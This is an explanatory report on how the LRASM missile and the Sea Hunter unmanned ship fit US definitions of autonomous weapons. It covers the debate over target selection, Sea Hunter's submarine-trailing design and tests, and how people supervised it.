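The official descriptions of the test flights suggest that the wording changed more than the missile did. Lockheed Martin said that in the August 2013 test the missile passed its waypoints and "transitioned to autonomous guidance", then flew towards the target using its sensor, descended, identified the ship and hit it. NAVAIR described the same steps in the August 2017 test in almost the same words, except that the missile "transitioned to mid-course guidance".

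The software may still have changed between the prototypes and the production missiles, which differed in other ways, and the Navy could have added an unannounced restriction on what the missile may attack. But no public account describes such a restriction, and the upgrades that DOT&E lists were meant to improve the missile's targeting.

The two labels can also both be correct, because they describe different things. An engineer can call guidance autonomous when the missile steers itself without help, while Directive 3000.09 reserves the word for weapons that can select their own targets. DARPA apparently used the word in the engineer's sense in its 2013 announcement, ten months after the directive appeared. NAVAIR mixes the two senses in the phrase "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms", but a guidance algorithm alone can't make a weapon semi-autonomous in the directive's sense.

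The label also meant that LRASM did not need the senior review or waiver it would have needed if officials had classed it as an autonomous weapon. That gave the programme a reason to prefer the new label, but there is no public evidence that officials chose it for that reason.

### Recognition or selection

Markoff's article also quoted Peter Asaro, a co-founder of a group of scientists that campaigns for limits on military robots. Asaro wanted to know whether people designated the targets or the systems themselves determined what counted as a target. By calling LRASM semi-autonomous, the Pentagon was in effect saying that people designated the targets.

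The official description of an attack is consistent with a person choosing the target. In its report for 2017, DOT&E wrote that an aircraft launches LRASM "against a target ship" and gives it an "initial target cue". But a cue could contain anything from a rough position to a detailed description, so DOT&E's account doesn't show how precisely the person specified the target.

Paul Scharre, a principal author of the directive, and Michael Horowitz defended the distinction between such missiles and autonomous weapons. A week after Markoff's article, *Are “precision-guided munitions” really “killer robots”?* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2014) introduced an article they had written for Politico on how smart weapons differ from "killer robots". In exchanges with Gubrud, they proposed a slightly different definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, as one meant to engage only individual targets or specific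 groups of targets that "a human has decided are to be engaged". They wanted to use the word "decision" only for people, because applying it to machines raised confusing questions about intelligence and free will.

Gubrud replied that machines clearly do make decisions, and that LRASM makes one whenever it approaches an unknown ship. It attacks if the signals match its stored data well enough. The required score can be high, but it can't be set at complete certainty, or the missile would never attack anything. The missile has only a description of the ship the officer chose, so it has to decide whether the object in front of it fits.

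He therefore proposed a simpler test, under which any weapon that completes an attack without further human intervention is autonomous. Hitting the ship its operator wanted means the weapon has worked properly, but doesn't make it semi-autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz objected that a test like this would also cover the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed on the noise of a ship's propellers. If such weapons had always been autonomous, they argued, the debate would be a fuss about nothing.

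Gubrud accepted that many existing missiles would count as autonomous. He suggested that a treaty could exempt older weapons and concentrate on new ones, and he wanted to ban LRASM. The exemption deals with the Wren, but it means his definition alone can't determine which weapons to ban. The treaty's drafters would still need a reason to treat LRASM differently from an older homing missile, and that reason has to come from how much of the targeting is left to the missile.

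### Three orders to the same missile

LRASM's role in choosing the target depends on its instructions. An officer might send it to attack one named ship, a particular group of ships with one preferred target, or any warship of a certain type in an area.

| Order | What the person chooses | What the software settles | Directive 3000.09 | Gubrud's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack this destroyer | The ship | Which object is that ship | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
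| Attack this flotilla, cruiser first | The group and the order of preference | Which member to hit | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Attack any destroyer of this class in this area | A description and an area | Which ship to hit, if any | Unclear in 2012, autonomous under the 2023 text | Autonomous |

The directive's answers assume that the crew has done what it can to keep other ships out of the area the missile searches.

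#### One named ship

Suppose an officer picks a particular destroyer and the missile finds three ships, two of them neutral. The officer has chosen the target, but the missile has to identify which of the three ships it is. If the missile mistakes a neutral ship for the destroyer, the officer's choice does not protect that ship.

Gubrud's point about the required score matters here. Suppose the missile examines one of the three ships at random. With a low required score, the software might accept the destroyer 95% of the time and each neutral ship 10% of the time. If it accepts the ship it is looking at, the chance that this is the destroyer is:

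0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10 + 0.10) ≈ 83%

With a stricter setting, the missile might accept the destroyer 70% of the time and each neutral ship 1% of the time. The chance that an accepted ship is the destroyer would rise to about 97%, but the missile would reject the destroyer 30% of the time instead of 5%.

Someone has to decide how many missed targets to accept in order to avoid one attack on a neutral ship. That person may be a programmer who doesn't know which ship will be attacked. The public accounts don't say whether an aircrew can adjust this trade-off for a busy strait or an empty ocean. Gubrud would require a person to confirm any decision that a ship is the selected target. LRASM could meet that condition only if its data link worked late in the flight and carried enough information for that person to judge.

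The Pentagon's label is fair for this order. Calling recognition "selection" would hide the difference between a missile that searches for a chosen ship and one that searches for something to attack. But the label doesn't indicate how reliably the missile recognises the ship, and neither does the public test record.

#### A group with a preferred ship

Suppose the officer selects a flotilla of one cruiser and three destroyers and wants the cruiser hit. If the missile finds the cruiser, the case is much like the attack on a named ship. If it doesn't, it might attack nothing or attack the nearest destroyer, depending on its instructions. The directive allows either, because the officer selected the whole flotilla. Scharre and Horowitz's definition would too, since a person has decided to engage the group.

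The software then picks the individual ship, but the officer can still predict which one if the ranking is fixed and the officer knows where the ships are. Prediction is much harder if the ranking depends on what the missile detects. For example, a missile programmed to attack whichever ship looks least well defended might choose a different one from minute to minute. The directive does not distinguish between the two kinds of ranking, but Gubrud does, and his proposed rules would forbid autonomous weapons from setting priorities according to the situation.

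If seven missiles follow the same ranking, they all attack the cruiser. The crew can spread them out by assigning each missile a ship before launch, or the missiles can divide the ships among themselves in flight. Gubrud described a Lockheed Martin video in which LRASM picks one ship from an enemy fleet, possibly while in contact with other missiles. The video shows what the company wanted customers to expect, but no published test account describes missiles dividing up a fleet.

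#### Any warship of a type

In the last case, the officer orders an attack on any destroyer of a certain class within a marked area, with no particular ship in mind. The officer may not know whether one is there. If the missile finds one, it attacks a ship that nobody had decided to attack. This case comes closest to what the New York Times meant in 2016 by "missiles that can decide what to attack".

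The two sides are closest on an attack where the order names only a type of ship. Gubrud wanted a rule that no autonomous system may ever search for a general class of target. Scharre and Horowitz's definition requires "specific" targets or groups, so this attack probably would not count as semi-autonomous under it either. Gubrud joked that if a person only had to nominate the target, even the Terminator might count as semi-autonomous. That is unfair to their definition in this case, though he was right that they had not explained what "specific" meant.

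There is no public evidence that American crews have used LRASM in this way, and it is unclear whether they could. A missile that can recognise a class of ship from its library has much of the ability it would need. The rest may depend on what the planning software lets a crew enter.

Even the instructions loaded into the missile might not show whether an officer chose the targets or left the missile to find them. Suppose two destroyers of the same class are in the marked area. An officer could enter "any destroyer of this class" after seeing both ships and deciding to attack them, or without having seen either, leaving the missile to search for whatever is there. Gubrud proposed that weapons keep an encrypted record of each targeting decision and the data behind it, so that inspectors could check that a person had made it. To distinguish these two attacks, the record would also have to include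 what the officer knew at launch.

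## How Sea Hunter was designed to follow a submarine

DARPA wanted the ship that became Sea Hunter to find a submarine, follow it for weeks and leave any attack to others. The LRASM missile, by contrast, ends its flight within minutes of finding its target.

The agency started the programme, ACTUV, in 2010 because of diesel-electric submarines. Underwater, these run on batteries charged by their diesel engines and are so quiet that a ship using passive sonar, which only listens, may not hear them. *DARPA robotic sub-hunting ship will set sail this spring* (2016) reported that diesel submarines had repeatedly come within attacking range of US ships in war games with allies, and that the best way to keep track of one was to follow it closely.

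Trailing submarines this way takes a whole warship for each one. Scott Littlefield, ACTUV's programme manager, called trailing "resource intensive" in *DARPA's Scott Littlefield shares the latest on drones at sea* (Aitoro, 2017) and said a cheaper unmanned ship could take over the job. A modern destroyer costs well over $1 billion and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day to run, according to *Inside the Navy's New Autonomous Sub-Hunting Warship* (Dillow, 2016). In DARPA's *ACTUV Christening Embargoed Media Roundtable* (2016), Littlefield gave a target of $20 million for each unmanned ship, a building cost of $22 million to $23 million for the first, and running costs of $15,000 to $20,000 a day.

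The comparison flatters the unmanned ship somewhat. Its building cost leaves out design and software, and a destroyer can also sink the submarine.

DARPA's *ASW Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) Phases 2 through 4* (2011), a notice to contractors, called for a "continuous overt trail of threat submarines". "Overt" means that the submarine's crew may know about the ship. This makes trailing easier because the ship can use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and detects the echoes. Even a submarine with silent motors reflects sound. Following a submarine openly also makes it hard for the submarine to surprise anyone.

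### From first contact to a trail

Defense Update's *Autonomous ASW* describes the concept as it stood after DARPA chose a builder in 2012. The table's last column shows where each stage falls in the eight steps of an attack.

| Stage | What happens | Step of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Floating sonar sensors, dropped by an aircraft or ship, pick up a possible submarine | Search and detect |
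| Approach | The unmanned ship sprints to the area | Search |
| Confirmation | Its medium-frequency sonar checks that a submarine is there and narrows down its position | Detect |
| Close tracking | Higher-frequency sonars and magnetometers, which sense the magnetic effect of a steel hull, follow its movements | Track |
| Identification | A very-high-frequency sonar builds an image of the hull in sound, to show which submarine it is | Classify |
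| Shadowing | The ship follows openly, keeps clear of traffic and reports home | Track |

Sea Hunter was designed to hunt submarines, but not to select a target for attack, authorise an attack or carry one out. The CAPTOR mine did all three, releasing a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Sea Hunter was unarmed, although Pentagon officials told reporters that later unmanned ships might carry weapons.

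Following a submarine can still help prepare an attack on it. Defense Update explains that the shadowed submarine would be vulnerable if it moved against friendly forces. Whoever ordered an attack on the submarine might rely on Sea Hunter's identification of it.

The software also partly determined which submarine the ship followed. Littlefield explained that a person would order the ship to search a particular place, and it would trail a submarine it detected there without waiting for another order. If an allied submarine were there, the ship might follow that one instead. This would be a nuisance, but an operator could correct it, unlike a mistaken torpedo strike.

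### A ship without a crew

DARPA at first expected Sea Hunter to be a semisubmersible, a vessel that runs mostly underwater. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) instead proposed a trimaran, which has a narrow central hull and a smaller hull on each side for stability. DARPA's *ASW Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) Phase 2* (2012) records a contract of about $58.5 million for SAIC to design, build and demonstrate the trimaran. The part of SAIC that held the contract became a separate company, Leidos, in 2013.

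Sea Hunter is 132 feet (40 metres) long and has a fibreglass hull with a foam core. It displaces about 135 to 140 tons fully loaded, including about 40 tons of fuel. Two diesel engines drive separate propellers, and DARPA's *ACTUV christening media kit* gives a top speed of 27 knots in early tests.

DARPA required a ship that no one would need to board during a mission. According to DARPA's *ACTUV*, this freed the designers from many of the usual demands of layout, access and crew support. People can enter Sea Hunter for maintenance, but it has no living quarters. But no one is aboard during a mission to fix a broken pump, and the U.S. Naval Institute says DARPA required 60 to 90 days at sea without maintenance. Duplicate engines and radars let the ship keep going after some failures.

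Littlefield said a mission was planned to last 70 days, including the trip out, waiting, trailing and the trip home. The time available for trailing depends on the ship's speed. Dillow gives a range of 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots, which takes only 35 days. San Diego to the waters off Japan and back is about 9,800 nautical miles, so a ship making the trip at that speed would have almost no fuel left for trailing. It would have to travel more slowly or start from somewhere closer, such as Guam. At 8 knots, the voyages that the Naval Institute lists as possible on one load of fuel total roughly 19,000 nautical miles, or about 99 days.

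Raytheon supplied the main sonar. Rees (2013) reports in *DARPA's ACTUV Program to use Raytheon's 5th Generation Hull Mounted Sonar* that the company designed it to search for, detect, locate and track submarines without a human operator. It could also warn of torpedoes, which matters because each sonar pulse reveals the ship's position.

### Keeping up with a submarine that runs

A submarine captain who hears the pulses will probably try to get away. If the ship loses contact for 10 minutes, a submarine moving at 5 knots will be within 0.8 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 2 square nautical miles. At 20 knots, it could be 3.3 nautical miles away, and the area to search grows to about 35 square nautical miles.

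If the ship knows which way the faster submarine went and runs directly after it at 27 knots, the gap closes at the difference between their speeds:

t = 3.33 / (27 − 20) ≈ 0.48 hours, or about 29 minutes

Catching the slower submarine would take about two minutes. These times depend heavily on the ship's speed, which varies with the waves and the fuel on board. If rough seas held Sea Hunter to 22 knots, the 29-minute chase would take 100 minutes. Even at full speed, running the wrong way for the first 10 minutes would add more than an hour to the chase. Noise from the water and engines also makes sonar work poorly at high speed, so the ship might have to slow down to find the submarine again.

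The submarine's battery is the main reason to expect the ship to win. The power needed to move a hull through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so 20 knots takes about 64 times as much power as 5 knots. If a full battery lasts one hour at 20 knots, the submarine in the example uses about two thirds of its charge by sprinting for 39 minutes, including the 10 minutes before the chase begins. By the cube rule, Sea Hunter could run at 27 knots for about three days, so the chase uses less than 1% of its fuel.

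The submarine can't do this twice without recharging its batteries, which means running its diesels near the surface with an air pipe above the water. The diesels make it noisier, and radar can detect the pipe. Some newer submarines can generate electricity without outside air and stay down for weeks, but usually only at low speed. Under DARPA's concept, Sea Hunter would outlast those too. It would not have this advantage against a nuclear submarine, which can stay fast and submerged without needing to recharge.

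### Tactics from a computer game

The ship's endurance only helps if it searches in the right place after losing contact. In April 2011, before anyone had written the tracking software, DARPA released a free simulator to collect ideas. It worked with the commercial naval game Dangerous Waters and let players control one of several possible versions of the unmanned ship. The official announcement, which DefenceTalk printed as *DARPA Anti-Submarine Warfare Game Goes Live* (2011), said the simulated submarines used real evasion techniques. Players had to follow them through commercial shipping and could send their tactics to DARPA, which promised to build the best ones into the prototype.

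In *Can a New Sub Chaser Learn From the 'Crowd'?*, Cacas reports that players downloaded the simulation more than 30,000 times and uploaded more than 5,000 results. Rob McHenry, who then ran the programme, said several players had succeeded in parts of the simulation where his team had failed. He also said some submarine-hunting specialists were very sceptical.

Their doubts were reasonable, because a tactic that beats a simulated submarine may work only because of a flaw in the simulation. McHenry was also still describing a semisubmersible, which would have handled differently from the trimaran DARPA later built. The game was a cheap way to find tactics worth testing, but DARPA's 2016 briefing on the finished ship doesn't mention it, so it is unclear whether the ship used any player's ideas.

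NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) approached evasion with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does. JPL's *ACTUV* describes one model for following a submarine and another for finding it again. JPL looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. An invented example shows why this helps, with percentages for the ship's chances of regaining contact.

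| | Submarine sprints away | Submarine creeps away |
|---|---|---|
| Ship runs in the submarine's last known direction | 90% | 30% |
| Ship searches nearby | 20% | 80% |

If the ship always runs, a submarine captain who has worked this out will creep, and the ship will succeed only 30% of the time. If it always searches nearby, the captain will sprint, and the ship's chance of success will fall to 20%. Choosing between the two at random with equal probability gives the ship a 55% chance whatever the submarine does. Software that follows such a strategy is hard for the submarine's captain to predict, but the ship's supervisor also can't know exactly what it will do next.

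### Turning collision rules into software

Sea Hunter had to follow a submarine among ferries, tankers and yachts. The international collision regulations, COLREGS, were written for ships with a human crew keeping watch, so software has to turn the rules into measurements and thresholds.

The first job is to detect the other vessel. Sea Hunter carried three radars and a receiver for the Automatic Identification System, through which ships of more than 300 tons are supposed to broadcast their positions. The software then has to work out whether the two vessels will come too close. If r is the other vessel's position relative to Sea Hunter and v is its relative velocity, and neither vessel turns or changes speed, they are closest at time:

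t = −(r · v) / |v|²

The distance between them at that moment is |r + vt|. For example, if Sea Hunter is heading north at 12 knots and a cargo ship 4 nautical miles east and 3 north of it is heading west at 16 knots, the formula gives a time of 15 minutes and a distance of zero. They will collide unless one of them changes course or speed.

The rules on who acts depend on how the two vessels are approaching each other. This table applies to power-driven vessels in sight of one another.

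| Encounter | How to recognise it | Who gives way | Usual manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both | Each turns to starboard (right) |
| Crossing | Paths cross from the side | The vessel that has the other on its starboard side | Turn or slow down, and avoid passing ahead |
| Overtaking | One approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (directly sideways) | The overtaking vessel | Pass well clear on either side |

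The cargo ship is crossing from Sea Hunter's starboard side, so Sea Hunter gives way. An immediate turn of 30 degrees to starboard would take it about one nautical mile behind the cargo ship. NREC, a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, built the software that plans such routes from charts, sensor data and the ship's mission. Touchton, who was Leidos's chief autonomy scientist, adds in *Developing and Evaluating Safe Navigation of Autonomous Ships at Sea* (2016) that the ship should avoid manoeuvres that are legal but would surprise or alarm a nearby crew.

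Which vessel must give way can depend on the vessels' types as well as their geometry. A powered vessel normally gives way to a sailing boat, even where the table would make the sailing boat give way. DARPA's *Wanted* (2015) called radar a "90 percent solution" for detecting ships but less suitable for identifying their type. The agency asked companies for cameras and other sensors that could image ships from 4 to 15 kilometres away, and for software to read the lights and shapes that vessels display to show their status. At the example's closing speed of 20 knots, imaging a ship at 15 kilometres gives about 24 minutes' warning, and at 4 kilometres less than seven.

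The regulations also require ships to keep a lookout by hearing. When DARPA christened the ship in April 2016, its software could not yet recognise the whistles and bells that vessels use in fog, though the agency had tested the idea on another platform. DARPA used a satellite link to connect radio calls from other ships to a person ashore.

#### Ships that break the rules

If the cargo ship were coming from the other side, it would have to give way and Sea Hunter would have to hold its course and speed, but the cargo ship's crew might be asleep. The regulations let the vessel with right of way act once it is clear that the other isn't giving way, and require it to act when the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. The software has to define both moments numerically. If Sea Hunter turns too early, the cargo ship may turn as well and put them back on a collision course, but if it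 waits too long, there may not be enough room to avoid a collision.

Some captains might break the rules on purpose. JPL expected surface boats to help submarines escape, and a boat could do this by repeatedly getting in Sea Hunter's way. Littlefield said the collision software would in effect make Sea Hunter run away from any vessel that came too close. This protects against boarding, but it could also let a cheap fishing boat drive a $20 million ship away from the submarine it was following.

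The designers could let Sea Hunter accept smaller gaps while trailing, but that would increase the danger to innocent vessels. *SEA HUNTER and Maritime Autonomous Behaviors*, a Leidos presentation (Barton and Brintzinghoffer, 2018), lists the "tolerable level of risk to execute goals" as one consideration. NREC says the operating rules could change with the situation, the mission and the local captain's discretion, so people could adjust at least part of this tradeoff. The published descriptions don't specify the smallest gap people could allow.

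Leidos tested the navigation software before the ship was ready. It ran about 22,000 simulated encounters, written by officers qualified to stand watch, and then more than 100 tests on the water with a 42-foot workboat. The simulations could cover far more situations than the boat tests, but only those that someone had thought to include. The boat also made a 35-nautical-mile voyage along the Gulf coast, guided only by a chart and radar, according to Shephard Media's *Leidos' autonomy system completes voyage*. Observers on board did not steer.

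### What the supervisor decides

DARPA called its arrangement "sparse supervisory control". Littlefield said a person would send Sea Hunter to a place and tell it to wait there, and the ship would plan the route and avoid traffic on the way. A person would then have to order the search for a submarine and any later change of mission. An operator could also take over and steer the ship remotely.

Public descriptions differ on how closely people would supervise the ship. DARPA (2016) said it would remain "under human supervision at all times", but *Unmanned U.S. frigates to stalk submarines* (2010) described only intermittent communication with operators. Both can be true if someone is always responsible for the ship but only checks on it periodically. The New York Times's phrase "without any help from humans" describes the hours between those checks better than the whole mission, since people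 decided where the ship went and what it did there.

How far the ship can go without supervision depends on what it does when the link fails. DARPA's programme page, its notices to contractors and its 2016 briefing don't give a procedure for this. Collision avoidance runs on the ship's own computers, so it would keep working, but the ship would lose remote steering and the satellite connection for radio calls, and nobody could change its mission.

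If Sea Hunter lost its communications link, it might continue the trail, wait at an agreed place or go home. If it continued, it could follow a submarine into another country's waters with no one able to stop it, and its reports would not get through. But if it stopped following whenever the link failed, an enemy could help a submarine escape by jamming the signal.

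## What Sea Hunter did at sea and how it was supervised

Leidos tested its navigation software on a workboat that stood in for the unfinished Sea Hunter. By November 2014 the boat had spent 42 days on the water and run 101 test scenarios, according to Leidos (2014). In the collision tests, one other vessel met, crossed or overtook the boat, and the software had to keep the two at least one kilometre apart. The company left encounters with several vessels, or with vessels that misbehave on purpose, for later.

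### From christening to transfer

DARPA christened Sea Hunter in Portland, Oregon, on 7 April 2016, and performance trials followed off San Diego that summer. Ball (2016), in *Leidos Completes Initial Performance Tests Of DARPA ACTUV USV*, reports that the ship met or beat its targets for speed, handling, stability and fuel use. A pilot still had to be on board for these first trials. The designers had deliberately made the ship hard to board, which was awkward for the testers. After the earliest trips, on the Columbia River, they added handrails, an anti-skid deck and a small bolted-on cabin, according to Pressman (2019), in *‘A.I., Captain’*.

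DARPA's *ACTUV Unmanned Vessel Helps TALONS Take Flight in Successful Joint Test* (2016) describes the ship's first payload, a parachute carrying a radar, a camera and a radio. The ship towed it at 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) for 90 minutes on each of two days. DARPA said the radar reached six times as far as it did at sea level. That is plausible, because the horizon formula used earlier gives a range to the sea surface of about 71 kilometres for a radar at 300 metres, six times the range for one at about 8 metres. Raising the equipment this high would help the ship spot traffic and stay in radio contact, but it could help find a submarine only if part of the submarine was above the water.

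Scott Littlefield, who ran the programme, said the team had until then concentrated on getting the ship's basic systems to work. He presented the trial as proof that the ship could take on missions "for which it wasn't originally designed".

Tests of the sensors and navigation software began in October 2016. During the trials, a person at a control station on another ship or ashore could steer Sea Hunter or give it a new mission, according to Shephard Media's *ACTUV demonstrator continues testing*. Between February and September 2017, the ship passed three increasingly difficult tests of whether it followed the collision rules, according to DARPA's *ACTUV “Sea Hunter” Prototype Transitions to Office of Naval Research* (2018). DARPA called the scenarios realistic but did not say how many encounters they included or how close the other vessels came. In August 2017 the ship also went to sea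 with equipment for dealing with mines.

DARPA handed Sea Hunter to the Office of Naval Research, which funds the Navy's science and technology, on 30 January 2018. The transfer came a year later than the two agencies had planned, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Robot Ship Moves Through System Tests*.

### To Hawaii and back

In late 2018 Sea Hunter sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back, a round trip of more than 8,300 kilometres (about 4,500 nautical miles). Leidos called it the first ship to make the voyage autonomously with nobody aboard, "except very short-duration boardings" by people from an escort vessel, who checked the electrical and propulsion systems (Seapower's *Sea Hunter MDUSV Reaches New Milestone for Autonomy*). The Diplomat's *US Navy's Anti-Submarine Drone Ship Sailed Autonomously From San Diego to Hawaii* (2019) says the boardings happened "periodically".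 Neither article gives the number of boardings.

Pressman describes one boarding in detail. About 1,500 nautical miles out, in nine-foot swells, one of Sea Hunter's two engines shut down. Some of the 14 support staff on the escort ship crossed over in an inflatable boat, traced the fault to a software setting, and had Sea Hunter running again in under an hour. It reached Pearl Harbor and made the 10-day return trip without incident.

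The navigation software apparently worked well throughout, so the voyage is good evidence that the ship could cross an ocean without a helmsman. It is much weaker evidence that the ship could look after its own machinery. DARPA had required 60 to 90 days at sea without maintenance, and this trip involved about 19 days of sailing if the ship averaged 10 knots. If a fault needing a boarding occurred at random once every 19 days on average, the chance of finishing a 70-day mission without one would be:

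e^(−70/19) ≈ 2.5%

But one fault is too few to establish the rate. If the true average were one fault every 95 days, this voyage would have had an 18% chance of at least one, and a 70-day mission would have about a 48% chance of none. Engineers can also correct a bad software setting permanently, which they can't do with a pump that wears out.

After the crossing, Sea Hunter was still used for testing rather than patrols. According to Pressman, it spent most of 2019 in dock and went out about once a month to test changes.

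### Working with destroyers

The Navy had ordered a second ship, Seahawk, in December 2017. Both ships took part in a Pacific Fleet exercise with unmanned systems in 2021. In May 2022 the Navy set up Unmanned Surface Vessel Division One to run its large crewless ships. That summer the ships went to the Rim of the Pacific exercise (RIMPAC), a multinational event around Hawaii.

C4ISRNET's *US Navy injects first-of-kind unmanned experiments into multinational exercise* (2022) gives the fullest public account of how people supervised the ships in fleet use. Seahawk worked with the destroyer USS Fitzgerald and towed a sonar array (a line of underwater microphones), while Sea Hunter worked with the destroyer USS William P. Lawrence and carried electronic warfare equipment.

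Nobody was aboard except when the ships entered or left port. A team on each destroyer operated the crewless ship and its equipment, and another team worked from San Diego. A chase boat carrying a master and a chief engineer followed each ship, and the two could board and take control in an emergency. Commander Jeremiah Daley, who led the new unit, said the ships would one day sail unescorted beyond the horizon.

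When one of the destroyers had to drop out of the exercise, the centre in San Diego took control of the crewless vessel it had been controlling. A programme official said the switch took "a few flips on a screen". The Navy had done this in tests but had not planned it for RIMPAC. The episode is some evidence that the Navy can keep control of a crewless vessel after losing the ship that controls it, but it doesn't show what would happen if the radio links failed too.

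DARPA wanted a ship that could take over a destroyer's job of trailing a submarine, but at RIMPAC the destroyer stayed and the crewless ship extended the reach of the destroyer's sensors. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Defense News that this was a sensible way to start but not the best long-term use of the ships. He thought commanders would have more options if the ships could operate independently. According to Janes (2022), the admiral in charge of the Navy's surface forces wanted to learn how to control the ships from more places than the 3rd Fleet's base ashore.

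### Deployment in 2026

In January 2026 a Navy commodore announced that both ships would stop being experiments and deploy that year (ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (2026)). Sea Hunter went to RIMPAC again, where it carried out surveillance alone and with other ships. It then travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026), which summarises a Leidos announcement. The ship had taken the same route on its return trip in 2018. The summary doesn't mention an escort or a boarding, so it is unclear whether the ship needed less help than before.

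Seahawk left San Diego in the autumn with the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) reported in October that the group was heading to the Middle East. The article also says the carrier's personnel had operated Seahawk during RIMPAC that summer, although ExecutiveBiz calls Sea Hunter the only ship of its type in the exercise. Both accounts draw on Leidos. Blueconomy's *La Marina americana manda per la prima volta una nave senza equipaggio* says Seahawk had practised refuelling at sea from the destroyer USS Chafee, which would let it stay out longer.

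Leidos says Seahawk can switch to other communications links if the main one fails, and that in testing it reached its waypoints without GPS. But an enemy who could jam one link might jam several, and the company's published description doesn't cover what the ship does if it loses them all.

The company also claims more than 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation for its vessels and software. Those hours equal about 580 days of sailing, spread over several vessels and more than a decade. The total would be better evidence of reliability if Leidos had also published how often a person had to take over or go aboard.

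### Whether it has held a submarine

No public account shows Sea Hunter or Seahawk finding a real submarine and staying with it unaided. But in early 2018 The Diplomat's *World's Largest Anti-Submarine Robot Ship Joins US Navy* included the widely repeated claim that Sea Hunter had "allegedly" tracked a submarine from one kilometre away.

The claim probably goes back to the 2014 workboat tests, in which the boat had to keep one kilometre from another vessel. Tucker (2015), writing for Defense One, described six weeks of tests and about 100 scenarios, which match Leidos's 42 days and 101 scenarios. He wrote that the boat had tailed a "target boat" at one kilometre. A news agency report from the same week, AFP's *Future US Navy* (2015), said that following another boat at that distance would be the next test. Three years later, the target was being described as a submarine. The workboat could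 hardly have tracked one underwater, since Tucker says its only sensors were commercial radar components, and radar doesn't work through seawater.

DARPA's programme page, *Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel*, said the work focused on demonstrating submarine tracking. Defense One's *Pentagon prepares to test its sub-hunting drone vessel* (2015) lists "robust continuous tracking of quiet submarine targets" among the goals. When DARPA declared the programme a success in 2018, its list of completed trials covered collision rules, the towed parachute and the mine equipment, but did not mention a submarine. The Diplomat says the trials included "long-range tracking capabilities" but gives no details.

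RIMPAC 2022 came closer to submarine hunting, because Seahawk was towing a sonar meant for submarines. Daley said the ship's sensors had contributed directly to the commander of the sea battle, but he didn't say that they had found a submarine. Because the equipment was not yet fully connected to the Navy's sensitive networks, a team away from the destroyer received the data and passed them to the team on board. The crewless ship was useful in helping people search, but it did not pursue submarines alone in the way the headlines described.

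The Navy may have done more with Sea Hunter than it has disclosed. It has a reason to hide how well it can follow submarines, because an enemy could use the details to escape. In 2019, visitors without clearance could not see below the ship's deck. There has been no public demonstration of Sea Hunter trailing a submarine unaided, but that doesn't mean the ship can't do it or that the Navy has never tried it.

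Secrecy doesn't fully explain the silence about whether Sea Hunter ever trailed a submarine. The Pentagon's testing office disclosed that the Navy had fired seven LRASM missiles at a ship in 2025 but kept the results classified. DARPA could likewise have announced a successful trail without giving the range or the method, and it had good reason to advertise success at the ship's main task. In 2018 the Office of Naval Research was still planning tests to automate the processing of sensor data and to develop behaviours for particular missions. Sea Hunter would have needed both to trail submarines on its own. On balance, the public evidence suggests that the full capability was unfinished when DARPA's programme ended, but it doesn't establish what happened later.

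To support the claim about stalking submarines over thousands of miles, Sea Hunter would have to follow a submarine for days while the submarine's crew tried to escape, with no sonar operator elsewhere interpreting the echoes. Following a cooperative submarine for an hour would show only that the sonar and steering worked together.

### Official and press descriptions of supervision

At the christening, DARPA promised human supervision "at all times", and Littlefield gave an assurance that sailors would decide how, when and where to use the ship. *US Military Christens Self-piloting Ship* (2016), a Reuters report published by Marine Link, said the ship was designed to cruise for two or three months "without a crew or anyone controlling it remotely". Both descriptions can be true if "controlling" means steering.

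Some later articles are harder to defend because they treat a ship that steers itself as one that nobody supervises. The Maritime Executive's *Sea Hunter Sails to Hawaii Autonomously* (2019) says the ship can shadow submarines for months "without human contact", but also mentions people boarding it during a much shorter trip. It also presents a design goal as something the ship could already do. SOFREP's *The Navy's sub-hunting drone ship sailed all the way to Hawaii* says the ship's builders made it to hunt submarines without any human assistance.

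The official wording is also imprecise, because "at all times" doesn't specify how closely anyone is watching. Supervision was close in the operations with detailed public accounts. Fourteen people followed the ship to Hawaii, and a chase boat followed each ship at RIMPAC. These were precautions for prototypes, and the people following were not steering the ships. But because these ships were escorted, there is little public information about how the Navy would supervise a ship alone for months, which is the situation both the officials and the headlines were describing.

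### What arming the ship would change

Sea Hunter fell outside the 2012 directive because it was unmanned and carried no weapon. At its christening, Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, imagined putting four or six missiles on such a ship. "There's no reason to be afraid of a ship like this," he told reporters. According to Marine Link, he said people would make any decision to use offensive lethal force.

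DARPA's director, Steven Walker, said much the same three years later. Seapower's *DARPA Director Praises Navy's Aggressive Use of Autonomous Sea Hunter* quotes him as wanting "to have that lethal decision rest with the human", and notes that the Navy hadn't said whether it would test weapons on the ship. Neither man said whether the person had to choose each target or only approve attacks on targets the software had found.

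Adding a weapon would bring the ship under the directive, but the result would depend on what the software was allowed to do.

| Arrangement | What the software decides | Treatment under the 2012 directive |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon, ship reports the submarine's position | How to follow | Outside the directive |
| Torpedo fired at a submarine that an operator has picked | How to reach that submarine | Semi-autonomous, ordinary approval |
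| Torpedo fired at any submarine matching a stored description | Which submarine to attack and when | Autonomous, senior review twice |
| Gun firing automatically at incoming missiles | Which missile to shoot and when | Senior review, because the exemption for defensive weapons covers only crewed ships and bases |

The last row matters for Work's assurance, which covered only offensive force. An automatic gun for self-defence would have been consistent with that assurance, but would still have needed approval from the three senior officials.

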